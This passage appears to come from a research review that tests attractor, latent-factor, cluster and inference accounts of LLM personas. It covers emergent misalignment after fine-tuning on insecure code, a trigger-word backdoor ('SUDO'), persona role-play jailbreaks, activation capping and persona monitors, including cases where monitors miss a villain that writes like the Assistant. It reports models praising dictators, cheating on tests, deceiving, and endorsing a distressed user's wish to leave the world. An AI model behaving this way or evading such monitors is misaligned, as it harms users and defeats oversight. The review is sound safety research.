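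One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, a score of 5 out of 100 would reach 87 after 30 replies. The growth would continue until it reached some limit, perhaps the most effusive that language can be. The attractor would then be a property of the interaction between the two copies, not of either one alone. Sharpened sampling could strengthen the effect by favouring whatever is already likely.

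Such a high rate is strong evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show whether the copies would return to bliss if someone interrupted them with an unrelated question.

Ko and Geiping looked for endpoints in more ordinary discussions. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Most debates ran for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a text embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that debates on different topics could be compared. In self-play, all the models' replies began in the same area, then gradually separated, with each model ending in its own region.

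The models still separated when Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with neutral discussion, so the endpoints were not just a product of the assigned roles. They were not just a product of chance either, since repeated debates with three different random seeds ended in similar places.

The evidence that the regions are separate is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they treat any score above 1 as separation. However, their score for model A with nearest neighbour B is equal to

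S = 1 + W_B/W_A + g²/W_A

where W_A and W_B are the average squared distances of each model's endpoints from their own centre, and g is the distance between the two centres. The score is therefore always above 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A low score does not prove that two regions overlap either, because the spread may lie in directions that have nothing to do with the difference between the models. The diverging trajectories and repeated endpoints are better evidence.

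These experiments also measure text, not activations, so a model with a fixed verbal habit would have its own region even if nothing inside it pulled conversations there. A judge model found clear differences in manner between the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5, and Grok 4.1 agreed with its partner least. In neutral discussions, each model's stated opinion also settled at its own level and did not become steadily more extreme. Manner and opinions are parts of a persona, but a model can have a stable conversational style without stable values.

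*Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) applied a similar idea to DeepSeek V3, an open model. Bricknell gave the model the 1,000 longest chats from an existing dataset and asked it after each one to describe which part felt "most alive right now". Bricknell then embedded the answers and clustered them, and four methods for choosing the number of clusters all gave five. A simple classifier predicted an answer's cluster from the original chat with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

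The clusters may well reflect the chats more than the model. About 20% of the chats were nearly pornographic, and they produced a "sensual / embodied" cluster. A commenter pointed out that the emotional wording of the request might have created the clusters, and suggested repeating the test with a very different question. DeepSeek answered just one question, once per chat, so the test couldn't show whether a conversation converges on a persona over several turns or returns to it after leaving.

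### When two different models meet

A partner with a different style exerts a continuous push. Ko and Geiping compared how a model ended its debates against another model, which they call mixed-play, with how it ended them in self-play. For model A debating model B, they define the pull as

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

where m is A's endpoint in the mixed debate, and s_A and s_B are the two models' endpoints in self-play on the same topic. If α is 0, A made no progress towards B's usual endpoint. If α is 1, it went the whole way in that direction.

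GPT-4.1 nano had the largest average pull, at 0.665, and Claude Haiku had the smallest, at 0.266. In 17 pairings, the two models ended 23.6% closer together on average than in self-play. The effect was largest when GPT-4o mini was paired with GPT-4.1 nano (68.0%), while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Most models therefore shifted toward their partners' style but kept some of their own. The recurrence predicts this pattern under a constant push, but a model with a fixed response to each message would also produce it.

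The figures for pull are probably too high. The line from s_A to s_B starts at a noisy endpoint, so it points partly back towards A's own average. A second self-play debate by A would also tend to end closer to that average, and the formula would count this as pull from B even though B was absent. For the same reason, a model with more consistent endpoints would appear more resistant to pull. Researchers could get a baseline by repeating each self-play debate and calculating α for the second run as if B had taken part.

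The reduced distance between the models may simply reflect shared content. Two opponents in one debate respond to each other's points, so their replies share content that replies from separate debates do not.

Changes in specific traits are easier to interpret. Models commented more on the conversation when paired with Claude Haiku than in self-play, and they became more flattering when paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. Opinions were less predictable. Gemini, GPT and Qwen generally moved towards neutral positions, GPT sometimes came to support the statement it was supposed to oppose, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. A persona's manner and its opinions may therefore respond differently to a partner.

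These debates don't show whether A would return to its usual style without B, because B stayed until the end. Researchers could test this by replacing B with a second copy of A after 20 turns. A might go back to its usual style, or its earlier replies might keep it near B's. Either result would be more informative than the endpoint of a longer debate.

### Are there stable regions with boundaries?

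Beckmann and Butlin count only a few characters as personas, and they propose that each one occupies a stable region of persona space. Such a region must attract and hold the model, and must also govern its behaviour across many unrelated subjects. Moving within a region would be like a change of mood, and only moving into another region would count as a change of persona.

The hypothesis is clear enough to test, but the conversational evidence for it is limited. Part of that evidence is the Assistant's resistance to leaving its region, but a model that responds only to its latest message would also stay put until a message moved it. The evidence for a conscious-machine region is that activations in one conversation stayed within a range far from the Assistant. That range could be a separate region or one position on a continuum where a steady push held the model.

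Their two small experiments give more evidence about the role of conversation history. If the Assistant Axis represents the user while the model reads a user's message, the model has to recover its own persona when it begins to reply. One way it can do this is through the stored keys and values, since editing only those changed Qwen's answer to "who are you?" from "ghost in the machine" to "language model".

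This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the latest message matters most, but history may have the most influence when the latest message is neutral. The stored history can determine the answer to "who are you?" because the question does little to favour one persona over another, whereas a request for a checklist strongly favours the Assistant, whatever came before. Researchers could test this by making the same edit to the stored values and varying the next message from an open question about identity to a technical request.

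### Bringing back the Assistant

A harmful persona can appear during a conversation without any fine-tuning, for example after a series of messages about risky financial advice. Beckmann and Butlin cite Ududec and colleagues (2026), who found that once a conversation has brought out an evil persona, it is difficult to steer the model back. This looks like a basin of attraction, but the transcript, which the model rereads at each turn, could cause the same difficulty.

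Each harmful reply is evidence that the model is playing a villain, so a single polite correction would have little effect even if the model had no tendency to stay in the evil region. A basin would be supported if reversing the persona took more evidence than inducing it did, after accounting for the replies the model has added since.

Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen moved away from the Assistant persona and later returned to it. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the Assistant Axis fell as it began to comply. The position fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader could research investments. After enough requests for explanations, it was back in the Assistant's normal range. Qwen then refused to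 help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as an Assistant attractor, but the questions that brought the Assistant back were the kind that normally keep a model in that persona. They pushed the model back, so this was not a return that followed simply from the first push ending. The refusals also suggest that some of the broker persona remained. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions. The comparison is rough because those questions were different, but a normal position on the axis did not guarantee normal behaviour. A control conversation with the same practical questions and no broker would show how much of the difference came from the earlier conversation.

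### Holding the persona in place

If the Assistant does not reliably return by itself, developers can limit how far the model moves away from it. The activation capping that Lu and colleagues developed applies a simple rule to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position along it that the rule allows. If τ is 8 and the activation is at 5, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and moves the activation to 8. If the activation is at 10, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount.

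Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a set of 912,000 responses, which they report is close to the Assistant's average. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, at every token. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, this reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. The rate without capping was 65% to 89%, so a reduction of this size would still leave it at about 26% to 35%.

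They found no overall loss of performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. However, they chose the best setting after comparing many thresholds and layer ranges on these tests, so the balance of safety and capability may be worse on new tasks.

Capping also helped in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, whose position gradually moved away from the Assistant. Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In the conversation about Qwen's consciousness, capping made the answers more measured and stopped the model from reinforcing the user's delusions.

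The cap stops an activation from going below τ but does not pull it towards any point above τ. Its success shows that position on the axis affects behaviour, but does not depend on a natural basin around the Assistant. A developer would have less need for the cap if the model had a strong basin there. The cap may still have a lasting indirect effect, because the capped replies and their stored activations become part of the conversation. Removing the cap halfway through would show whether these are enough to keep the model in the Assistant persona.

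Capping a model only during its own replies, rather than on every token, could stabilise its persona without changing how it represents the user. When Beckmann and Butlin did this with Qwen, its replies stayed near the Assistant and its activations on the user's messages hardly changed. The evidence so far comes from one conversation with one model.

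## Which model predicts what fine-tuning does to a persona?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effect on the persona carries over into every later conversation, whereas activation capping changes the persona only while the cap is in place. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is also a good test of the attractor, latent factor and cluster descriptions, because they predict different results.

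### What each description predicts

If a persona is a position on a continuous factor, training should shift the model along a direction that already exists. More bad data should shift it further, and all the behaviours that depend on the factor should change together. Suppose that z is the factor, and that an answer in domain d is harmful whenever a_d + λ_d z plus some standard normal noise is above zero. The rate of harmful answers is then p_d = Φ(a_d + λ_d z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Eliminating z from the equations for two domains gives

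Φ⁻¹(p₂) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁), where β = λ₂/λ₁

After this transformation, the rates of harmful answers about medicine and about cooking should fall on one straight line, whichever training settings moved z.

If the persona is an inferred identity, the training examples are evidence about who wrote them. The same content should then have different effects when it implies different authors, and training on harmless content should make the model harmful if the content implies a harmful author. Bad advice in several fields should also do more damage than the same amount in one field, because someone who gives bad advice about cars may still give good advice about medicine.

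The cluster description predicts jumps. After training, activations should fall either in the Assistant's group or in a villain's group, with few in between.

If the Assistant persona is an attractor, bad data should have little effect until the amount passes a threshold, and moving a model away from the Assistant should take more training than moving it back. A model that has moved only part of the way should return when the bad data stops. Good data would push the weights back even if the Assistant were not an attractor, so a fair test of this last prediction would continue training on data that favours neither persona.

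### The same code with a different purpose

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team got such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

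The most informative control used nearly the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The inference account predicted this, because a programmer who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably untrustworthy, while one who writes it for a security class is doing as asked.

Evidence also comes from training on harmless content. Beckmann and Butlin cite later work by Betley's group in which training on facts related to Hitler caused emergent misalignment. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who trained a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then expressed a desire for autonomy and a dislike of being monitored.

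These results count against the idea that models simply copy bad content into new subjects, but they do not show that the hidden variable is discrete. The Assistant would already supply vulnerable code to a user who asks for it, so a shift along a continuous "reckless" direction would hardly improve the model's predictions of those replies. The shift would improve its predictions more when the user asked for working code and got vulnerable code. A factor model can therefore explain the educational control too, as long as the factor describes the speaker and not the code.

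The control is also less reliable in smaller models. When Nadaf repeated it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%, if anything the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf also calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers. As expected, the insecure version would raise it more than the educational one in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. The behavioural evidence for this control therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o.

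### Training on a character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning on a character's answers with fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. Training on the evil character's answers caused much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice. It also barely affected scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, whereas incorrect advice lowered them.

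Su and colleagues conclude that the character implied by the training data matters more than errors in the data in causing misalignment. However, an evil character's answers are also more openly malicious than incorrect advice, so the two kinds of data differ in content as well as implied author. Incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in their models, but the same kind of data had a large effect on GPT-4o in earlier work. The difference between the effects of character and errors may depend on the model.

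They also trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 benign answers without one. The bad character appeared when the trigger was present and was almost absent otherwise. An attractor of training would be a set of weights, and one set of weights therefore need not correspond to a single persona.

Su and colleagues report that emergent misalignment, triggers and some jailbreaks involve overlapping representations of character. Nadaf describes this internal evidence as projections onto persona vectors, so it is correlational. Activations could move along an "evil" vector as a side effect of whatever makes the answers harmful. To show that character causes the behaviour, researchers have to change its representation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

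### Features that rise during training

In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight domains and on insecure code, and compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with 1,000 of the features whose average activation had risen, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

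The most effective feature, named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The increase in its activation during training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the sample.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training uses a representation the network already has. Some of the models trained this way referred in their reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or to DAN, a character from well-known jailbreaks.

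Beckmann and Butlin give another reason to think the representation already exists. Coding examples cannot plausibly teach a model how to give malicious medical advice or choose sinister dinner guests, so the model must already be able to produce such answers, and fine-tuning makes them more likely.

One factor is not enough to describe the change, though. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more satirical answers, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active than in models trained on subtle errors. Training on code led to more talk of control and privacy violations, while training on bad advice led to more harmful advice. No single feature's effect matched any of these patterns. Training therefore seems to move a model along several existing directions at once, in proportions that depend on the data.

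The misaligned models still have much in common. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) derived a general misalignment direction from the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Wang and colleagues report that removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. Their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

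### Forecasting and preventing a shift

If fine-tuning moves a model along known directions in activation space, developers can monitor those directions. Chen and colleagues used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination to predict how narrow training would change a model's personality. The traits often shifted together, so a rise in one trait's score does not necessarily mean that the model learned that trait in particular from the training data.

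Monitoring may also reveal a change before users could notice it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, with 6,000 examples in each. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

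Preventing the shift is harder, and the obvious method, steering the model away from the misaligned persona during training, can backfire. Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which this steering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensates. Suppose that training on the bad data would normally move the model to +1 on the persona direction, and steering subtracts 2. The weights then learn a shift of +3 to offset the steering, and when the steering stops, the model is at +3 instead of +1.

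The same arithmetic explains why steering towards a bad trait during training can help prevent it. If steering already supplies the +1, the weights don't have to change to supply it, and the trait disappears when the steering ends. Chen and colleagues used this method, which they call preventative steering. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues also tried penalising movement along a trait's direction, but this failed because the model learned the same trait through other directions. A persona vector can therefore be a good indicator of a change even if other directions can produce the same change.

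### How far does one lesson spread?

A factor model also predicts how much training in one domain will affect behavior in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models either to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic about law or medicine. They varied settings such as the amount of data, the learning rate and the length of training, then measured how often the persona appeared in the training domain and in others such as cooking and home repairs.

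The line fitted to each pair of domains is Φ⁻¹(p₂) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is the line that the one-factor model predicts. For example, suppose that α = −0.5 and β = 0.5. If half of the medical answers are unsafe (p₁), about 31% of the cooking answers will be too (p₂). If the medical rate rises to 84%, the cooking rate rises to 50%.

In all 14 pairs of domains shown in the main comparison, a single line for all five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). In a stricter test, predicting the results for a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3, in which training on extreme sports affected medical answers much less than in the other models (a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66).

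Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line. A lower learning rate reduced harm in other domains mainly because the model also learned less in the training domain. The choice of layers did change the line for unsafe advice. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training later layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of domains. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rates in the two domains were nearly equal.

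A single factor with fixed effects cannot produce two different slopes. One possible explanation is that training also teaches the model something specific to the training domain, which we can write as an extra term u:

Φ⁻¹(p₁) = a₁ + λ₁z + u

If training in the last layers relies more on u and less on z, the model can learn to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on its advice about home repairs. But activation steering did not reproduce the pattern, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why depth matters.

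The line also doesn't show whether change is gradual. It plots one rate against another, not against the amount of training, so a model that suddenly jumped from one end to the other would still fit. The line's shape could help distinguish a continuous factor from a discrete identity. Suppose a model answers as the villain with the same probability in every domain, and the villain and the Assistant each have a fixed rate of harmful answers in each domain. The untransformed rates would then form a straight line, whereas the factor model predicts a curve unless the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Comparing the two fits on Mukherjee and colleagues' data would be an easy test.

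### A persona subspace that exists before training

Wang and colleagues chose their persona features after fine-tuning, by looking for features that had become more active. Nadaf extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data, then tested whether the later misalignment depended on them.

Nadaf extracted them by first having the model produce a response under a neutral prompt. The model then read that response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The response tokens were identical, so the difference in their activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions and kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains, including code and sports.

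The four-dimensional subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces. This ratio is not strong evidence, because random subspaces are a very weak baseline. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. The shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style subspace, which is better evidence because it means the persona subspace mostly represents something other than style.

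Nadaf then intervened in four ways. The random comparisons used directions unrelated to persona.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout training | 0.0% misaligned answers | 27.7% with no removal; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Prevent the weights from updating along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% with no restriction |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
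| Remove the subspace only when the trained model generates text | 36% less misalignment | No reduction with a random subspace |

Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the injection, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A continuous factor predicts this pattern, but average rates could hide sudden changes in individual answers. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis, but removing only the part orthogonal to that axis still reduced misalignment to zero.

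Training without the subspace prevented misalignment entirely, but removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The trained model may produce the same behaviour in other ways, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

Editing the weights after training also failed. Nadaf tried to isolate the misaligned disposition from the ability to portray a bad character, but the edit reduced the portrayal more than the disposition. A second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight change, but this component made up only 0.3% of the change, and misalignment did not fall. A third cleared the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. The same strength of injection still brought the misalignment back, and when Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of what emerged lay in the space that the edit was meant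 to clear. The edit had failed to remove the representation, since there was no retraining that could have moved the weights back. All three edits translated activations into weights in the same way, so a different method might succeed.

### The shape of the loss

Nadaf also measured how quickly the loss rises when the weights move along persona directions. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Along a flatter direction, it might grow with the fourth power, and the same step would raise it by 0.0001. Nadaf argues that the strict form of the inference account predicts a flat direction, because training could then change the implied author with almost no increase in loss.

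The persona directions were not flat. Their measured exponent was 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions, and the method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial flat case. They were steeper than random directions, with 6.9 times the total curvature. If training on the original objective continued, it would pull back a small displacement along them more strongly than one along a random direction.

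This resembles the restoring force of an attractor, but it is weak evidence for a persona basin. Random directions also have a minimum, and the measurement covers only displacements too small to show whether there is a second minimum on the villain's side. Nadaf derived these directions from the weight changes of misaligned models, and training may favour steep directions regardless of what the model learns. We don't know how closely these directions correspond to the subspace in the activations.

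### Could the breadth be a by-product?

On a rival account, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of training and requires no persona. Training follows whatever directions reduce the error on the bad examples, and some of these directions happen to affect other answers. Nadaf concludes that the evidence instead favours inference about the author.

The removal experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model's score for the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to give reckless advice in the training domain, the accumulation account also predicts that no recklessness would spread. Nadaf scored both outcomes for alignment, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model lost a general disposition, the narrow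 skill or the ability to represent bad characters at all.

The existence of the subspace before training is not decisive either, because the accumulation account also needs directions that affect many subjects, and these could exist before fine-tuning. The small effect of ordinary data gives that account some support. Nadaf tracked the log probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers, which rose by 128 units after training on bad data from four domains and by 115 units after training on harmless data from four domains. General drift, rather than bad advice, can therefore explain about 90% of the rise. But it can explain very little of the visible misbehaviour, since the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the other model only 1.0%.

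The prediction about several domains received mixed support. With the total amount of bad data held constant, spreading it over four domains raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 units more than merging four separately trained adapters did. This difference was well below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for a meaningful effect, and it reversed when Nadaf took into account the probability of aligned answers. When the models generated answers, the four-domain model's misalignment rate of 26.9% was not reliably higher than the single-domain average of 15.4%, and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%. These results are too inconsistent to support Nadaf's general conclusion that spreading bad data over more domains makes misalignment worse.

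The injection experiment is harder to explain as a by-product. It involved no training, yet injecting directions extracted by contrasting descriptions of a speaker made the original model broadly misaligned. The two accounts may also be compatible. Beckmann and Butlin cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who found that training reaches a low error more easily by adjusting persona directions than by learning the narrow behaviour alone. If so, narrow training has broad effects because changing the persona is easier to optimise, and the persona representation explains which other behaviours change.

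Nadaf is the sole author and ran every experiment on one 14-billion-parameter model, trained with low-rank adapters. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models. The subspace came from a chat model, so it is unclear whether pre-training or post-training created it. Extracting it from the base model would answer this.

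### Is there a sudden transition?

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, misaligned answers appeared only once a substantial share of the examples was bad, but the toxic persona feature had already risen when only 5% were bad. The factor model can explain this apparent threshold without a basin. If a_d + λ_d z rises steadily from −4 to −3, −2 and −1, the rate of harmful answers goes from 0.003% to 0.1%, 2.3% and 16%. A test with a few hundred answers would probably find no harmful ones at the first two rates.

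Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during training, an abrupt turn in the direction a small adapter was moving. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found one around step 200 of the first phase of training on risky financial advice. But it did not coincide with a change in misalignment, and it did not recur in later phases. Even a reproducible turn would not by itself show that the model had crossed into another basin, since the path of gradient descent can bend for many reasons.

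### Quick recovery is not relapse

A little further fine-tuning can realign a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. Some other kinds of misbehaviour were still more common than normal after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

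Such a quick reversal counts against a deep villain basin, and it might suggest that the Assistant's basin pulls the model back. It need not conflict with the inference account, because training changes the weights less and less as the examples become predictable. The 6,000 bad examples therefore don't all count equally, and 120 good ones could outweigh them.

Suppose that a network answers as a villain with probability w and as the Assistant otherwise. The villain is ten times as likely as the Assistant to produce each bad example, and the ratio is reversed for good examples. When gradient descent adjusts the log odds of w, each step is proportional to the difference between w and the probability of the villain given the example. At w = 99%, the probability of the villain is 99.9% given another bad example and 90.8% given a good one. These differ from w by 0.9 and 8.2 percentage points,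 so a good example changes the log odds about nine times as much as another bad one, even though this setup has no attractor basin.

This also explains a result in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). Models trained to be safer or to be misaligned, and then trained in the opposite direction, quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. The paper attributes the return to a "rebound force", but the second stage used data that pushed the models back. Updates that shrink as training continues would also make the length of the first stage matter little.

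Rao and colleagues tested for lasting effects by training Qwen on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. At first, their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. The model recovered within 40 good examples and then seemed immune to further bad data, which looked like strong evidence for an Assistant attractor. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model became misaligned again. Nadaf points out that Rao and colleagues had generated the mismatched data themselves, so the mismatch does not explain away emergent misalignment in other studies.

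They also found smaller gradients during the good phases and suggest that the model may resist misalignment. We would expect smaller gradients if the good persona were an attractor, but they could also arise because a chat model already assigns high probability to sensible advice, and high-probability text produces small gradients. To demonstrate resistance, researchers would have to show that moving a model towards the villain takes more training than moving it back by the same amount, using examples that are equally probable under the model at the start of each stage.

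Earlier fine-tuning may still affect how a model responds to later fine-tuning. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, and found that the process was not reversible even with the same dataset. Over the rounds, the unsafety score after misalignment fell and the score after realignment rose, until they converged. If the model were moving between two separate basins, we would expect the two scores to stay apart. Their convergence suggests that the model was becoming harder to change in either direction. Its general usefulness also declined modestly.

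### Which predictions held up?

The latent-factor model best predicted the effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifts activations along directions that already existed, injecting those directions more strongly has a stronger effect, and a single line relates misbehaviour in different domains across several model families. But the simplest version of the model is wrong, because different datasets activate different combinations of features and the choice of layers changes how widely the learned behaviour generalises. A few shared factors plus some domain-specific learning would fit the results better.

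The inference account explains why the purpose of the code matters and why training on harmless facts about a villain can make a model act like one. Its prediction about several domains has little reliable support, and the educational control needs to be replicated in more models. These experiments favour a latent factor that concerns the speaker, but they don't show whether that factor is discrete.

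Evidence for jumps between clusters is missing, partly because researchers have reported averages and rates. Nadaf's misaligned Qwen never gave misaligned answers to some questions but gave them nearly half the time to others, so training had not moved it entirely into a villain cluster. It could have been switching between two clusters from one answer to the next, or each question could have had its own threshold on a continuous scale. Recording the activations for individual answers at several stages of training would help distinguish these possibilities.

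The attractor model's predictions fared worst. The apparent thresholds have simpler explanations, resistance is unproven, and the recoveries followed training on corrective or benign data. The steep minimum Nadaf found is compatible with a local pull towards the original model. To test for relapse, researchers could stop the bad training at several points and continue training each copy on the same neutral text, with an untouched model as a baseline. A basin would be likely if lightly trained copies returned to the Assistant while heavily trained ones became more villainous.

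## How does the choice of model change interpretability work?

Suppose a team runs a chat model for users who write in many languages. Some conversations move away from the Assistant persona, and the team has to detect them and restore it. What the team measures and changes depends on how it thinks of a persona.

| Description | Measurement | Alarm | Correction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
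| Continuous factor | Projection onto the Assistant Axis | Projection below a threshold | Add a vector or apply a cap | The axis or threshold does not suit the language, topic or persona |
| Cluster | Probability of belonging to each known group | Reply falls in a villain group, or in none | Regenerate the reply, or move the activation to the Assistant's group | There is no gap between the groups |
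| Inferred identity | Log odds of a villain against the Assistant | Log odds above a threshold | Edit the context or the training data | The real character is not among the candidates |
| Attractor | Share of a displacement that survives each turn | Share rises towards 1 | Push once past the boundary, or retrain | The transcript causes the return |

### Four monitors for one conversation

For a continuous factor, the team projects each reply onto the Assistant Axis, as Lu and colleagues did, and flags replies that fall below a threshold. Even a good threshold can produce mostly false alarms, because departures from the Assistant are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has left the Assistant, and the threshold catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of normal replies. In 100,000 replies, it flags 90 departures and 999 normal replies, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. Waiting for two low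 readings in a row removes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because a user who wants poetry may cause a low reading at every turn.

A cluster monitor calculates the probability that an activation h belongs to group k, which is πₖfₖ(h)/p(h) in the mixture model. These probabilities add up to 1 even when h belongs to no known group. If the density at h is 10⁻⁹ for the Assistant and 10⁻¹² for the villain, and the groups are equally large, the formula gives the Assistant a probability of 99.9%, although the reply may resemble neither. The monitor therefore also needs an alarm for low overall density, p(h), though an unfamiliar topic could set it off too.

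The team can monitor an inferred identity by having the model score each finished reply twice, once after a description of the Assistant and once after a description of a villain. If each of 200 tokens has a log probability 0.02 higher under the villain description, the total difference is 4, so the reply is about 55 times as likely under that description. If the starting odds were 1,000 to 1 against the villain, the villain's probability is still only about 5%. This method cannot detect a villain who writes exactly as the Assistant would.

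The fix would be to remove or rewrite the replies that count as evidence for the villain, or to change the training data. Training may change how only one character behaves, though. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes fine-tuning Qwen on documents claiming that Qwen3 believes something false. Afterwards, the model acted as if it held that belief when its system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. A team that trains the Assistant to refuse fraud should therefore check whether the model still refuses when a user asks it to play an insider-trading broker.

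If the team treated the persona as an attractor, it would copy the conversation, push the copy briefly and measure how quickly it recovers. Slowing recovery could give an earlier warning of a persona change than position does. In the two-well system from earlier, a conversation that pushes with strength f moves the resting state x towards the boundary, and small displacements from x shrink at a rate of 3x² − 1. This rate falls from 2 at f = 0 to 0.85 at f = 0.30 and 0.19 at f = 0.38, just before the system jumps to the other well. Over the same range, the resting state moves only from −1 to −0.63. If the persona has no basin, however, the team would be measuring only how the model responds to its transcript.

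### An English threshold in thirty other languages

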